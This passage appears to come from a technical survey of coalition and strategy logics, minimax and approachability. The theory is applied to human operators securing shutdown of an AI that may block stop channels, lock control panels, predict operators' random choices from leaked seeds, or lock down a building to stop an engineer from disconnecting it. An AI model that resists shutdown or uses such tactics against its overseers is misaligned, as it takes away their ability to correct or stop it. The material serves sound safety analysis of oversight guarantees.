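Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini (2011), in *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions*, exposed the gap in Pauly's theorem with a counterexample. It has one player, and the outcomes are the natural numbers. The player can force any infinite set of numbers but no finite one. The empty coalition can force every set that leaves out only finitely many numbers, so the outcome is certain to lie in each of these sets. All five conditions hold. Superadditivity, for instance, holds because removing finitely many numbers from an infinite set leaves an infinite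 set.

But no game form gives the player these powers. In a one-player game form, each action leads to one number, so the player could force the set containing just that number. Baston and Capretta don't limit their result to finitely many outcomes, but the counterexample also applies to their construction, since a player who names a set and a number in it can force that number.

Goranko and colleagues show that their added requirement on the empty coalition amounts to requiring that if all players together can force X, they can also force some single outcome in X. They call functions that meet all six conditions "truly playable", and prove that these are exactly the lists of alpha powers that game forms produce. Kroupa and Teheux show that the corrected theorem also follows from an earlier one by Peleg.

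If an application needs a function that is playable but not truly playable, adding one player is enough to turn it into a game form, as Goranko and colleagues show. The added player picks the final outcome from those the others have left open, and every nonempty coalition of the original players keeps exactly the powers it had.

Even with finitely many outcomes, game forms are also limited by the assumption that any action of the humans can occur together with any action of the AI. This assumption fails if, say, the AI can lock the control panel and so make some of the humans' actions impossible. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames* (2026) studies alpha powers without assuming that agents are independent of one another. We can still use a game form if we count attempts as actions, so that "try to press the button" stays available but has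 no effect if the panel is locked.

### Removing the contested sets from the stop-channel example

Under the original rules, the operators must send a stop command through one channel or cut the power. Suppose we let them use any combination of channels, including both or neither, while the AI can still block only one.

| Humans' action | AI blocks channel 1 | AI blocks channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop channel 1 only | r | s |
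| Stop channel 2 only | s | r |
| Both channels | s | s |
| No command | r | r |
| P (cut the power) | d | d |

This change favours the humans, who can force a clean stop by using both channels, continued running by sending nothing, and a stop with damage by cutting the power. They are therefore alpha-effective for all seven non-empty sets, while the AI can force only the trivial set {s, r, d}. No set is contested, so the AI gains no power by seeing or predicting what the operators do. With the new rows, the humans have the same guarantees they would have had under the old rules by always moving second.

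The operators need only one of the two new rows, the one that uses both channels, to guarantee a clean stop whichever side moves first. If they had that row but had to send some command, {r} would still be contested, and they could guarantee that the system keeps running only if they moved second.

Maximality isn't good for humans in itself. Suppose the operators keep their original three actions, but the AI can block any combination of channels, including both or neither. Again no set is contested, but the AI can prevent a clean stop by blocking both channels, even if the operators see the block before they act. The same is true if both sides get the extra options. Giving the operators more options therefore helps them only as long as the AI can't block both channels at once.

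## How do formal logics of ability express who moves first?

Formal logics of ability express the order of moves through the order of their quantifiers, "there is" and "for every". Coalition Logic's formula [C]φ expresses alpha-effectivity. The language has no symbol for beta-effectivity, but negation can express it. In the stop-channel example, let A be the AI and s the statement that the system halts cleanly. Then ¬[A]¬s means that the AI can't guarantee that the system won't halt cleanly, which is true exactly when the humans have a successful reply to every block.

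Li and Ju (2024), in *A minimal coalition logic*, read such a denial to mean that every action available to the AI "enables" φ, that is, φ is true in at least one outcome that can still follow that action. This reading matches the table more directly. Both blocks enable a clean stop because each column contains an s.

For every statement φ, [H]φ implies ¬[A]¬φ. In *Beyond Ability*, Wang points out that even if the converse also holds for every φ in the language, some sets can still be contested unless each set of outcomes has a formula that describes it. Suppose the only basic statement in the language is "there is damage". The humans can make it true by cutting the power and false by sending a command, so the converse holds for everything the language can express. The sets {s} and {r} are still contested, but no formula describes either of them.

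*Value Coalition Logic* (Wang, 2026) describes each state by the values of certain variables. It then merges the outcomes that agree on one variable and works out what coalitions can force in the smaller game form. In the stop-channel example, a variable that records damage merges s with r and leaves no contested set. A variable that records whether the system is running merges s with d, and {r} stays contested. So whether the order of moves matters depends partly on which differences between outcomes people care about.

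### The two orders in Strategy Logic

Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger and Nir Piterman introduced Strategy Logic, which has variables for strategies and quantifies over them directly. Bindings follow the quantifiers. For example, the binding (H, x) assigns strategy x to the humans. The symbol X means "in the next state".

| Power of the humans | Coalition Logic | Strategy Logic |
|---|---|---|
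| Alpha-effective for φ | [H]φ | ∃x ∀y (H, x)(A, y) Xφ |
| Beta-effective for φ | ¬[A]¬φ | ∀y ∃x (H, x)(A, y) Xφ |

The two formulas in the bottom row agree because of the duality between one side's beta powers and the other side's alpha powers.

Strategy Logic allows any number of quantifiers in any order, but Newman and colleagues report that no algorithm can decide, for every formula of the full logic, whether it is true in some model. Logicians have therefore looked for smaller languages that can still express something about who responds to whom.

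The two formulas in the table cover only the cases where the humans see everything the other side does or none of it. In practice, operators may see the AI's action but not a third party's, or know the AI's goals but not its action. One operator may also see the AI's action before acting, while another has to act without seeing it.

### When a winning reply exists but nobody knows which one it is

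*Intelligence in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Yuan, 2019) adds to Coalition Logic's operator a list of players whose actions the coalition knows. The formula [C]_B φ means that coalition C can achieve φ if it knows what the players in B will do. When B is empty and there is no uncertainty about the situation, the operator is the same as Pauly's original. In the stop-channel example, [H]_A s is true because human operators who know which channel is blocked can use the open one.

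The main illustration is the Battle of the Atlantic, in which the Allies chose convoy routes and Germany chose submarine routes. Germany won if the routes crossed, so the game resembles matching pennies. But for most of the period from summer 1941 to May 1943, one side was reading the other's coded messages and so was in effect moving second. This advantage switched sides several times. Neither side noticed that its code was insecure, because until May 1943 they never read each other's messages at the same time. An operator could similarly be wrong about whether an AI can read her commands.

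Knowing the other side's action isn't always enough. In a hypothetical version with three routes, route 1 is mined, but neither the British nor the Germans know which route is. Suppose the British learn that the submarine will take route 2. Route 3 would save the convoy, but as far as they know the mines could be on route 3, in which case they should take route 1. They know that a safe route exists, but not which one it is. Naumov and Yuan therefore count [British]_Germans (the convoy is saved) as false.

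The formal definition has this result because [C]_B φ is true only if, for every joint action of B, coalition C has a joint action that leads to φ

- whatever the remaining players do, and
- in every state that C can't tell apart from the actual one.

Let u be the submarine's route, c the convoy's route and m the location of the mines. The British would need ∀u ∃c ∀m, a convoy route that may depend on the submarine's route but has to work for every possible location of the mines. They have only ∀u ∀m ∃c, in which the convoy's route may also depend on where the mines are. Intelligence about the submarine moves ∀u in front of ∃c, but ∀m stays after ∃c.

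The Russians know where the mines are, and the British and Russians together can save the convoy, even though nothing the Russians do affects the outcome, because the definition assumes that members of a coalition pool their knowledge. Similarly, operators may have three stop channels, one with a broken cable. They may see which channel the AI has blocked and still not know which of the other two works. An engineer who knows which cable is broken gives the team a guarantee it didn't have, even if she has no controls of her own. A beta-effective coalition can therefore count on its reply only if it knows both the other side's action and the table.

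### How intelligence combines within a team

Intelligence Monotonicity is one of two axioms Naumov and Yuan use to describe how these powers change with what people know. If a coalition can achieve φ knowing B's actions, it can also achieve φ knowing the actions of a larger group that includes B, since it can ignore what it doesn't need. The axiom covers only the coalition's own information, so it doesn't account for what the AI may learn if operators install a monitor whose output the AI can also read.

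The Cooperation axiom, for groups B, C and D without common members, is:

[C]_B (φ → ψ) → ([D]_{B,C} φ → [C,D]_B ψ)

Suppose B is the AI, C an operator and D a technician. If the operator knows the AI's action, she can ensure that if the receiver is on, the system halts. If the technician knows both the AI's and the operator's actions, he can ensure that the receiver is on. By the axiom, the two of them together need to know only the AI's action to halt the system, because the technician can learn the operator's action from her.

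The axiom also explains why the two sides' beta powers in the stop-channel example don't produce a contradiction in this logic. [H]_A s and [A]_H ¬s are both true, and if we could combine them, humans and AI together could make s both true and false. But combining them would require each side to respond to the other, and the axiom doesn't allow that. D knows C's action in addition to B's, but C must act without knowing D's.

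The games that Naumov and Yuan study may end without reaching any outcome, which can make a formula misleading. An action that leads to no outcome counts as achieving every φ, because there is no outcome in which φ fails. If a modeller represented cutting the power as ending the game without an outcome, the humans would count as able to guarantee both a clean stop and continued running. Naumov and Yuan mention an additional axiom that excludes such games. Li and Ju avoid the problem by counting an action as available only if some outcome can follow it. The problem doesn't arise in the stop-channel table, because d is an outcome like any other.

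### Replies to an AI with a known goal

Goranko and Ju (2021), in *A Logic for Conditional Local Strategic Reasoning*, consider what a player can do when it knows another player's goal. They argue that a player who guards against everything others could do is usually too pessimistic, because others mostly pursue their own aims rather than just trying to obstruct. In their example, Alice is coming to campus to meet her supervisor in his office, the library or the café, and Bob wants to meet Alice. If all three are in a building with one entrance, Bob can wait at the entrance without knowing where she is going, but if he has to go to the right room, he needs to know her choice first.

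They call Bob's power in the first case "proactive" and in the second "reactive", and note that these correspond to alpha- and beta-effectivity. Both are conditional on Alice's goal, since Bob considers only those actions of hers that guarantee it. Three operators express what Bob can do. With the AI in Alice's place and the humans in Bob's, φ as the AI's goal and ψ as the humans', they mean:

| Operator | Meaning |
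|---|---|
| Cooperative | Some action of the AI guarantees φ and leaves the humans able to guarantee ψ. |
| Proactive | The humans have one action that guarantees ψ against every action of the AI that guarantees φ. |
| Reactive | For every action of the AI that guarantees φ, the humans have some action that guarantees ψ. |

Suppose the AI in the stop-channel example wants to send a report over channel 2. The report gets out before any stop takes effect, unless the AI itself blocks channel 2. The AI can therefore guarantee that the report gets out only by blocking channel 1. Operators who know this can use channel 2 and be sure of a clean stop without first observing the AI's choice. This gives them a proactive ability, although they are still not alpha-effective for {s} in the unconditional sense. If the report goes over a separate link instead, the AI can block either channel and still send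 it, so the operators have only a reactive ability.

The proactive formula can be true simply because the AI has no action that guarantees its goal. Suppose that goal is to prevent a clean stop. When both sides choose at once, neither block guarantees this, so the humans have no AI actions to consider, and the formula is true whatever ψ is, even if ψ is a clean stop. Anyone who uses these formulas should therefore also check [A]φ, which is true only if the AI has an action that guarantees its goal.

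Even when the formula isn't empty, it covers only an AI that chooses an action certain to achieve its goal. An AI might do something else if it malfunctions, has a different goal, or settles for a good chance of success. Goranko and Ju's objection to worst-case reasoning makes sense for Alice and Bob, but operators who rely on a conditional ability have to be right about the AI's goal. If they can't verify that goal, only the unconditional powers are guarantees.

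Goranko and Ju proposed axioms for their logic but did not claim that the axioms were complete, meaning sufficient to derive every formula true in all models. *Completeness of two fragments of a logic for conditional strategic reasoning* (2024) contains completeness proofs for parts of the logic.

### One human before the AI and one after it

In the formulas of Naumov and Yuan and of Goranko and Ju, all members of a coalition have the same information about the other side. Newman and colleagues drop this assumption. Their logic extends Alternating-time Temporal Logic, or ATL, which extends Coalition Logic to goals that span many steps, such as keeping a statement true forever. They attach an order of moves to each ability formula. To evaluate the formula for a single step, we go through the players in that order, writing ∃ for each member of the coalition and ∀ for everyone else. Each player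 sees the actions of all earlier players.

Suppose there are three players: a supervisor, an operator and an AI. The two humans share a control panel with two buttons. The supervisor sets the panel's mode, and the operator presses one of the buttons. In command mode, button 1 sends a stop command through channel 1 and button 2 sends one through channel 2. In power mode, either button cuts the power. As in the earlier example with a backup battery, the AI can block channel 1, block channel 2 or switch to the battery.

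| Mode and button | AI blocks channel 1 | AI blocks channel 2 | AI switches to battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command, button 1 | r | s | s |
| Command, button 2 | s | r | s |
| Power, either button | d | d | r |

Two humans and an AI can move in six orders, but these reduce to four cases because it makes no difference which human goes first when the two move consecutively. Newman and colleagues prove that a coalition's powers depend only on which outsiders' moves each member sees.

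| Who sees the AI's action | Order of moves | Smallest sets the humans can force | Non-empty sets they can force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither human | Supervisor, operator, AI | {s, r}, {r, d} | 3 of 7 |
| Supervisor only | Operator, AI, supervisor | {s, r}, {s, d}, {r, d} | 4 of 7 |
| Operator only | Supervisor, AI, operator | {s}, {r, d} | 5 of 7 |
| Both humans | AI, supervisor, operator | {s}, {r} | 6 of 7 |

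If both humans act before the AI, they can't even guarantee that the system halts, for the same reason as in the earlier battery example.

If only the supervisor moves after the AI, the operator has already pressed a button, say button 1. The supervisor can then choose power mode if the AI has blocked a channel and command mode if it has switched to the battery. The system halts in every case, so the outcome is in {s, d}. She can't guarantee a clean stop, because if the AI has blocked channel 1, command mode would leave the system running.

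If only the operator moves after the AI, the humans can guarantee a clean stop. The supervisor sets command mode before the AI acts, and the operator then presses the button for an open channel. Formally, there is a mode such that for every action of the AI there is a button that leads to s. The humans can't guarantee that the system keeps running, because in command mode the battery leads to s and in power mode a block leads to d. To guarantee that, both humans must see the AI's action first, so that the supervisor can choose power mode against the battery and command mode against a block.

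If only one of the two can watch the AI, it should be the operator, because her list includes everything on the supervisor's list plus {s}. The person who sees what the AI does must still be able to make the choice that needs to depend on it, so it isn't enough for just anyone on the team to see it before the team has finished acting.

In Coalition Logic, [C]φ describes the first row of this table, and the statement that the AI can't force ¬φ describes the last. Neither describes the rows in between. Newman and colleagues can also express the difference between two orders of moves in a single formula, such as "the humans can't guarantee a clean stop if both move before the AI, but can if the operator moves after it".

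### What follows from moving later

The number of sets never falls as we add humans who see the AI's action, because a coalition loses no powers when its members see more of what outsiders do. Newman and colleagues include this as an axiom. The axiom doesn't compare "supervisor only" with "operator only", because each human sees the AI's action in only one of the two cases. We have to look at the table to rank these two orders.

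An ordered effectivity function lists the sets each coalition can force under every order of moves. Newman and colleagues prove a representation theorem for these lists, like the one for alpha powers. A list comes from some game exactly when it satisfies two requirements:

- Under each single order, the powers are maximal and meet the playability conditions, including the correction for infinitely many outcomes.
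- Across orders, the powers satisfy the axiom about moving later.

The first requirement lets them find a separate game for each order, and they combine these into one game with two stages. In the first stage, each player names a natural number. In the second, the players play one of the separate games, selected by their ranking from smallest to largest number. Each coalition member names a number larger than every number she has seen, so she ranks after all the outsiders who moved before her, and possibly after others too. By the axiom, the coalition can force at least as much in the selected game as it should be able to force under the actual order.

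The coalition also can't force any set missing from its list for the actual order, because maximality puts the set's complement on the other players' list, and they can force that complement in the same way.

The theorem means that the axiom about moving later is the only general law connecting a coalition's powers in different orders. If we know what the humans can force when both act before the AI and when both act after it, we have lower and upper limits on their powers in the orders in between, but we can't calculate those powers exactly from this information. A safety case for a team in which only some members see the AI's action therefore needs its own analysis.

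The logic is also limited because it puts all players in a single sequence. Suppose two operators each watch only the AI system assigned to them. No sequence can represent this, because the operator who moves later also sees everything that happened before the earlier one moved. Newman and colleagues suggest replacing the sequence with a partial order, in which some players have no fixed position relative to each other.

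### How hard it is to check a guarantee

Checking whether the humans have a given power means evaluating a formula in a model of the system. If the model lists the outcome of every combination of actions in every state, this takes time polynomial in the size of the model in Newman and colleagues' logic, as it does in ATL. But the list can be very long, with 2²⁰ entries (more than a million) per state for twenty players who have two actions each.

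A modeller would usually write a short program that computes the outcome from the actions. For such compact models, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that it can be solved using memory polynomial in the size of the input and is at least as hard as any other problem that can be solved this way. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for PSPACE-complete problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

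Newman and colleagues show that memory is sufficient by searching the tree of possible moves one branch at a time, so the checker stores only the current combination of actions and the states reached so far. To show the problem is this hard, they turn any formula of the form ∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ … into a game. Each variable becomes a player who chooses 0 or 1, and the coalition of x players can win exactly when the formula is true. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the two sides alternating moves.

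The results are better when the number of players is fixed, because the problem is then in both NP and co-NP. If the humans can force the outcome, their strategy is a short proof of this, and if they can't, the opposing side's strategy is a short proof of that. A checker can verify either proof quickly, although finding it may still be hard. These results don't matter for the panel, which has three players and a small table, but they could matter for a large organisation in which many people and many AI agents act in turn.

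Newman and colleagues also prove that in their logic it makes no difference whether later players see the earlier players' current actions or know their whole strategies.

### What an action leaves for others to decide

Alpha powers show what a coalition can guarantee, but not what its actions leave open to everyone else. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over two-agent general concurrent game frames* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026) studies "actual powers", which include this information. A set of outcomes is an actual power of a coalition if some joint action of the coalition guarantees that the outcome will be in the set, as for an alpha power, and also leaves every outcome in the set possible. *Seven kinds of equivalent models for generalized coalition logics* (2025) had already defined both kinds of power.

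Chen and colleagues give an example in which two AI-driven robots control a warehouse gate. Robot a can open the gate, close it or delegate the decision to robot b, which can open or close it. If robot a delegates, robot b decides, unless delegation is broken, in which case the gate closes.

| Robot a's powers | Delegation works | Delegation is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha powers | {open}, {closed}, {open, closed} | {open}, {closed}, {open, closed} |
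| Actual powers | {open}, {closed}, {open, closed} | {open}, {closed} |

With broken delegation, robot a has no action that leaves both outcomes possible. {open, closed} is still one of its alpha powers, but only because every superset of an alpha power is also an alpha power. Every coalition has the same alpha powers in both cases, so the beta powers are the same too. If robot b were a human supervisor, we could not tell from either list of powers that she had lost her say over the gate.

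When there are finitely many outcomes, the smallest alpha sets are actual powers, because if an action ruled out one of the outcomes in such a set, the coalition could force a smaller set. Actual powers can also include larger sets. In the version of the stop-channel example in which operators can use both channels or neither, their smallest alpha sets are {s}, {r} and {d}. Their actual powers also include {s, r}, because they can send a command through one channel and leave it to the AI whether the system halts.

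Coalition Logic can't express this difference. According to Chen and colleagues, it is the same logic whether interpreted with alpha powers or actual powers. Valentin Goranko and Sebastian Enqvist's Socially Friendly Coalition Logic can express the difference with the formula [C](φ; ψ₁, …, ψₖ), which means that coalition C has an action that guarantees φ and still lets the other players bring about any one of ψ₁ to ψₖ by a suitable response.

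A designer could use such a formula to require that an AI be able to avoid damage while leaving people a choice between stopping the system and letting it run. The AI in the panel example can meet this requirement by switching to the battery, which rules out damage but still lets the humans get a clean stop in command mode or continued running in power mode. But the humans have to know that the AI has switched, since the same settings can lead to other outcomes if it has blocked a channel. The formula also doesn't require the AI to take such an action, only to have one available.

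Chen and colleagues count an outcome as possible even if it depends partly on the environment. If the system might halt by accident after the AI's action, a clean stop would be among the possible outcomes, though nobody could bring it about. Before concluding that people still have a choice, one has to check that their own actions decide between the outcomes.

Chen and colleagues characterise the lists of actual powers that can arise with two agents. Their result covers ordinary game forms and more general models in which a player may have no available action, one player's action may make another's impossible, or the same actions may lead to different outcomes. With three agents, their conditions are still necessary, but they give a counterexample to show that the conditions are no longer sufficient. The characterisation therefore doesn't yet cover a team such as the supervisor and the operator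 facing an AI.

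## Can humans protect themselves by randomising or hiding their choice?

Randomising protects humans as long as the AI can neither see nor predict which action the lottery selects. In the stop-channel example, a secret coin toss guarantees them a clean stop with probability of only ½. They are still not alpha-effective for {s}, because the AI may happen to block the channel they use.

A mixed strategy is a lottery over actions, and the draw is the action it selects on a given occasion. How well a mixed strategy protects the operators depends on what the AI knows about the draw.

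### Knowing the odds, predicting the draw and seeing the draw

An AI that knows only that the operators toss a fair coin can do no better than pick either channel to block, and half of the commands get through. Naumov and Yuan describe security games, in which a defender assigns guards or patrols to targets by lottery and the attacker, like this AI, knows the probabilities but not the draw. The US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service have used such games to plan their work.

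Suppose the AI can also predict the draw correctly with probability q. If it blocks the predicted channel, a command gets through only when the prediction is wrong, so the operators get a clean stop with probability 1 − q. With two channels, q is at least ½, because an AI that was wrong more often than right could block the other channel instead. At q = 1, the operators never get a clean stop, just as if the AI had seen the draw.

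| What the AI knows | Clean stop, 2 channels | Clean stop, n channels | Clean stop, 100 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The odds | ½ | 1 − 1/n | 0.99 |
| A prediction that is right with probability q | 1 − q | 1 − q | 1 − q |
| The draw | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table assumes the AI can block one channel and that all channels are equally likely to be drawn. Extra channels help only if they make the draw harder to predict. An AI that predicts the draw correctly nine times out of ten lets through a tenth of the commands, whether there are two channels or a hundred.

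A partial leak does less harm when there are many channels. *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) describes a random choice as creating information, with one bit created when two moves are equally likely. With 64 equally likely channels, the draw creates six bits. An AI that learns one bit must still guess among 32 channels, so a command gets through with probability 31/32. If the AI learns five bits, the probability falls to ½, and if it learns all six, the probability is zero.

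The operators' source of randomness can leak too. Software usually computes its "random" numbers from a starting number called the seed, so an AI that knows the program and the seed can work out every draw in advance. The operators would then be playing a fixed strategy that only looks random. De Alfaro and colleagues note that when a player's strategy is fixed, the history of the game determines each of that player's moves, so the opponent can counter the strategy at every step.

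### Why knowing the odds doesn't help the AI

The reason is von Neumann's minimax theorem. Let x be the humans' lottery, y the AI's lottery and u(x, y) the probability of a clean stop when they use these lotteries. The theorem covers any finite set of actions on each side:

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y)

On the left, the humans choose their odds first and the AI replies knowing them. On the right, the AI chooses its odds first. Both sides equal the same number, called the value of the game.

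In the stop-channel example, suppose the operators use channel 1 with probability x and channel 2 otherwise. They get a clean stop with probability 1 − x if the AI blocks channel 1, and x if it blocks channel 2. The smaller of these is largest at x = ½, where both equal ½. If instead the AI announces that it will block channel 1 with probability y and channel 2 otherwise, the operators can get a clean stop with probability equal to the larger of y and 1 − y, which the AI minimises by choosing y = ½. So the value is ½ whichever side moves first. Without randomisation, the max-min was 0 and the min-max was 1.

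The best lottery for the humans is the one that does best against an AI that knows the odds and chooses the reply that is worst for the humans. They therefore lose nothing by telling such an AI the odds. For the same reason, the operators gain nothing by learning the AI's odds if it has chosen them well. If the AI doesn't oppose a clean stop, the operators may get more than the value. Telling the AI the odds can then change the result, but it can't push the probability of a clean stop below ½.

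The operators still have to choose the right odds. If they use channel 1 seven times out of ten and the AI knows this, it blocks channel 1 and lets through only 30 percent of the commands. The right odds aren't always even. Suppose channel 1 always works when open, but channel 2 works only 60 percent of the time. If the operators flip a fair coin, an AI that blocks channel 1 reduces the clean-stop probability to 0.3. They do better by using channel 1 with probability 0.375 and channel 2 with probability 0.625, which gives them a clean-stop probability of 0.375 whichever channel the AI blocks. They use the less reliable channel more often because the AI has more reason to block the other one.

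The theorem is also about expected scores, and two choices with the same expected score can differ in ways that matter to the operators. If a stop with damage scores ½, cutting the power and tossing a coin between the channels both have an expected score of ½. But cutting the power always halts the system, while tossing a coin leaves it running half the time.

Finally, the humans must be able to randomise jointly, as one player. Suppose two operators each send half of the stop command over one of two channels, the AI blocks one channel, and the command works only if both halves go through the open one. If the operators toss one shared coin in secret, they get a clean stop with probability ½. If each tosses her own coin, the probability is ¼, and no other way of randomising separately can guarantee more. If they use channel 1 with probabilities a and b, they succeed with probability ab against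 one block and (1 − a)(1 − b) against the other. The product of these is at most 1/16, so at least one of them is no more than ¼. But if the operators knew the AI's odds first, both could use the channel it blocks less often and succeed at least half the time. The order of moves therefore matters again, even though the operators share a single goal. To close the gap between ¼ and ½, they need a shared random draw that the AI cannot intercept.

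### Trying again after a failed command

If a failed command only wastes time, the operators can send another. De Alfaro and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which one player throws a snowball at the left or right window while the other stands behind one of them. If the snowball misses, they play another round. A thrower who chooses the window by coin toss each round eventually hits with probability 1.

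In the same way, if operators toss a new coin for each command, the chance that the system is still running after ten attempts is about one in a thousand. On average they need two attempts. No number of attempts is certain to be enough, so de Alfaro and colleagues call such a success "almost sure" rather than "sure". A fixed sequence of channels doesn't guarantee even almost sure success, because some sequence of blocks would stop every command.

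An AI that can partly predict the draws slows the operators down. With q = 0.9, they need ten attempts on average, and there is about a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) that the system is still running after ten attempts. Both figures hold only if the AI doesn't get better at predicting, but each attempt gives it another example of how the operators choose.

Operators can combine the lottery with the power switch by sending up to three commands and cutting the power if all three fail. The system then always halts, so they keep their guarantee of {s, d}, and against an AI that knows only the odds, they suffer damage one time in eight. This guarantee depends on the power switch still working after three failed commands.

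### Hide-or-run

Sometimes humans get only one attempt, but the AI also has only one chance to stop it. De Alfaro and colleagues study this situation in a game called hide-or-run. One player hides behind a small hill and wants to get home. The other has a single snowball. In each round, the first player hides or runs and the second waits or throws, each without seeing the other's choice.

| Runner's action | Opponent waits | Opponent throws |
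|---|---|---|
| Hide | They play another round | The snowball is gone, so the runner gets home |
| Run | The runner gets home | The snowball hits the runner, who loses |

Suppose the runner runs with a small probability p in each round. He loses only if he runs in the same round his opponent throws, and the probability of that is at most p. If the opponent never throws, the runner eventually runs and gets home. So he wins with probability at least 1 − p against any opponent, and he can bring this as close to 1 as he likes by making p smaller.

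But the runner can't win with probability exactly 1. If he never runs, an opponent who always waits keeps him behind the hill forever. If he might run in some round, the opponent can throw in that round and may hit him. De Alfaro and colleagues call this "limit-sure" winning, because the runner can win with any probability below 1 but not with 1 itself.

The runner's expected wait also grows without limit as he lowers his risk toward zero. At p = 0.01 he runs a risk of at most 1 percent, but against an opponent who never throws he needs 100 rounds on average. At p = 0.0001 he needs 10,000.

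An engineer might be in the runner's position if she has to walk to a server room to disconnect an AI that can lock the building down only once. A lockdown during her walk shuts her out for good, but if the AI uses it while she is still at her desk, she can disconnect the AI later. By leaving at an unpredictable moment, she can make it very unlikely that the AI locks the building down during her walk.

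If the AI sees when she leaves, this no longer works. It can wait while she stays at her desk and lock the building as soon as she sets out, so her chance of success falls from nearly 1 to 0. If she instead sees the AI's lockdown decision before she chooses in each round, she is certain to succeed, because she can leave if the AI has waited and stay if it has used the lockdown.

The order of moves matters here only if the side that moves second knows what the first side chose. *Pure Strategies in Imperfect Information Stochastic Games* (2015) reproduces a game with simultaneous choices by having the runner choose first and his opponent reply without seeing the choice. An engineer who sets out an hour before the AI decides is therefore as well protected as one who sets out at the same moment, as long as the AI doesn't find out.

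In this game, the engineer can still protect herself by randomising if the AI's sensor sometimes gives false alarms, which help her more than missed detections do. Suppose the sensor raises an alarm in 99 percent of the rounds in which she leaves and in 1 percent of the rounds in which she stays. If she leaves with probability 0.0001 per round, the AI's best policy is to lock the building at the first alarm. Almost all alarms are false, so the AI catches her only about 1 percent of the time, and she can reduce this further by leaving even less often. If the sensor still missed 1 percent of departures but had no false alarms, the AI could wait for an alarm and catch her 99 percent of the time, however rarely she left.

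De Alfaro and colleagues' method can check fairly quickly whether one player can win in the limit-sure sense, taking time proportional to the square of the game's size. The problem is much harder for a team whose members draw separately. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (2026) proves that it is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it.

### Why lotteries aren't enough for several goals

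The minimax theorem applies when the payoff is a single number, such as the probability of a clean stop. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) shows that the theorem has no direct counterpart when a player has several goals. In its example, one player chooses a number x between 0 and 1, the other chooses y between 0 and 1, and the first player wants x = y. She can match y if she knows it, but no choice of x guarantees a match if she doesn't.

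This could arise in oversight. Suppose an AI makes one request a day, either routine or risky. Each risky request takes a reviewer one day of work, and that work can wait. The operators have to decide whether to book a reviewer before they know which kind of request will arrive. They want both to book enough reviewer days for the risky requests and to avoid paying for more days than they need.

Let x be the probability that the operators book a reviewer and y the probability that the request is risky. To meet both goals on average, they need x = y. If they know y, they can set x to match it. If they don't, they can secure either goal alone, by always booking a reviewer or never booking one, but they can't secure both. So even when they randomise, the operators are beta-effective but not alpha-effective for the pair of goals. Unlike in the stop-channel example, an AI that knows x can choose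 which of the two goals to defeat.

Over many days, however, the operators can meet both goals without knowing the AI's odds. They book a reviewer for tomorrow whenever today's request was risky. The number of bookings then never differs from the number of risky requests by more than one, so the average difference per day tends to zero. The operators don't need to predict requests because they can correct each day's error the next day.

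### Blackwell's approachability theorem

*An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (Blackwell, 1956) gives the general condition under which repetition helps in this way. Each round produces a list of numbers, one for each goal, and the humans want the average list to end up in a set C. They can choose a different lottery each round, based on everything that has happened so far.

A set C is approachable if the humans have a strategy that makes the distance between the average and C tend to zero with probability 1, whatever the AI does. The definition in *Response-Based Approachability and its Application to Generalized No-Regret Algorithms* (2013) also requires the average to approach C at a rate that doesn't depend on the AI's strategy, so the humans can work out in advance how many rounds they need for a given accuracy.

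The theorem applies to sets that are closed (they include their boundary) and convex (they contain the straight line between any two of their points). We write m(x, y) for the expected result of one round when the humans use lottery x and the AI uses lottery y.

C is approachable if and only if ∀y ∃x: m(x, y) ∈ C.

The condition on the right is beta-effectivity with lotteries. If the humans can secure a result against every lottery of the AI when they know the lottery, they can secure the same result as a long-run average without knowing it. They only need to see what happened in earlier rounds.

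The strategy works by correcting the average after each round. *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability* (2015) describes the steps:

1. If the average so far lies in C, the humans can do anything.
2. If it lies outside C, they find the nearest point of C. The direction from that point to the average shows how far off they are on each goal, and they use these errors as weights to combine the goals into a single number.
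3. They then use a lottery that keeps the expected value of this number on C's side of the boundary, whatever the AI does.

Such a lottery exists because of the minimax theorem. The humans can answer each of the AI's lotteries with an expected result in C, and therefore with an acceptable value of the combined number. For a single number, the humans can answer every lottery exactly when they have one lottery that works against all of them. Abernethy and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the humans can secure every weighted combination of their goals in a single round, they can answer each of the AI's lotteries with an expected result in C.

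We can also see how fast the average approaches C. Let d be its distance from C after t rounds, and suppose no single result is more than K away from the nearest point in step 2. The choice in step 3 ensures that the next result doesn't, on average, add to the error in its current direction. So t²d² grows by at most K² per round on average. After T rounds, the average squared distance is at most K²/T, and the typical distance is at most K/√T. The humans need a hundred times as many rounds to make this last bound ten times smaller.

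If the condition fails, the AI has a lottery that the humans can't answer, and it can use it in every round to keep the average away from C. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration* (2013) states that either the player can approach a convex set or the opponent can exclude it. So closed convex sets of long-run averages are never contested the way {s} is in a single play. For example, if the operators test the stop channels every day, they can secure an average rate of clean stops of ½ by tossing a coin, and an AI that also tosses a coin can exclude any higher rate.

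Convexity is necessary. Suppose the operators in the reviewer example want to have booked a reviewer every day if most requests turn out to be risky, and never if most turn out to be routine. They could do this if they knew the AI's odds. But the AI can make only routine requests for a thousand days and then only risky ones for two thousand. To meet their goal after the first thousand days, the operators must have booked almost no reviewers. By the end, two thirds of the requests are risky, so they need to have booked a reviewer every day, but they can't have done so on more than about two thirds of the days. The set of outcomes they want is not convex because it contains "never book" and "always book" but not the mixtures between them.

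Even for convex sets, checking whether the condition holds can be hard. According to *Approachability, Regret and Calibration*, the problem is NP-hard even if C is a single point. Where the condition holds, the operators can use standard learning methods. Abernethy and colleagues show how to turn any approachability strategy into a "no-regret" algorithm, and vice versa. In the long run, a no-regret algorithm does about as well on average as the best fixed choice in hindsight.

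### What repeated play has to do with the beta-core

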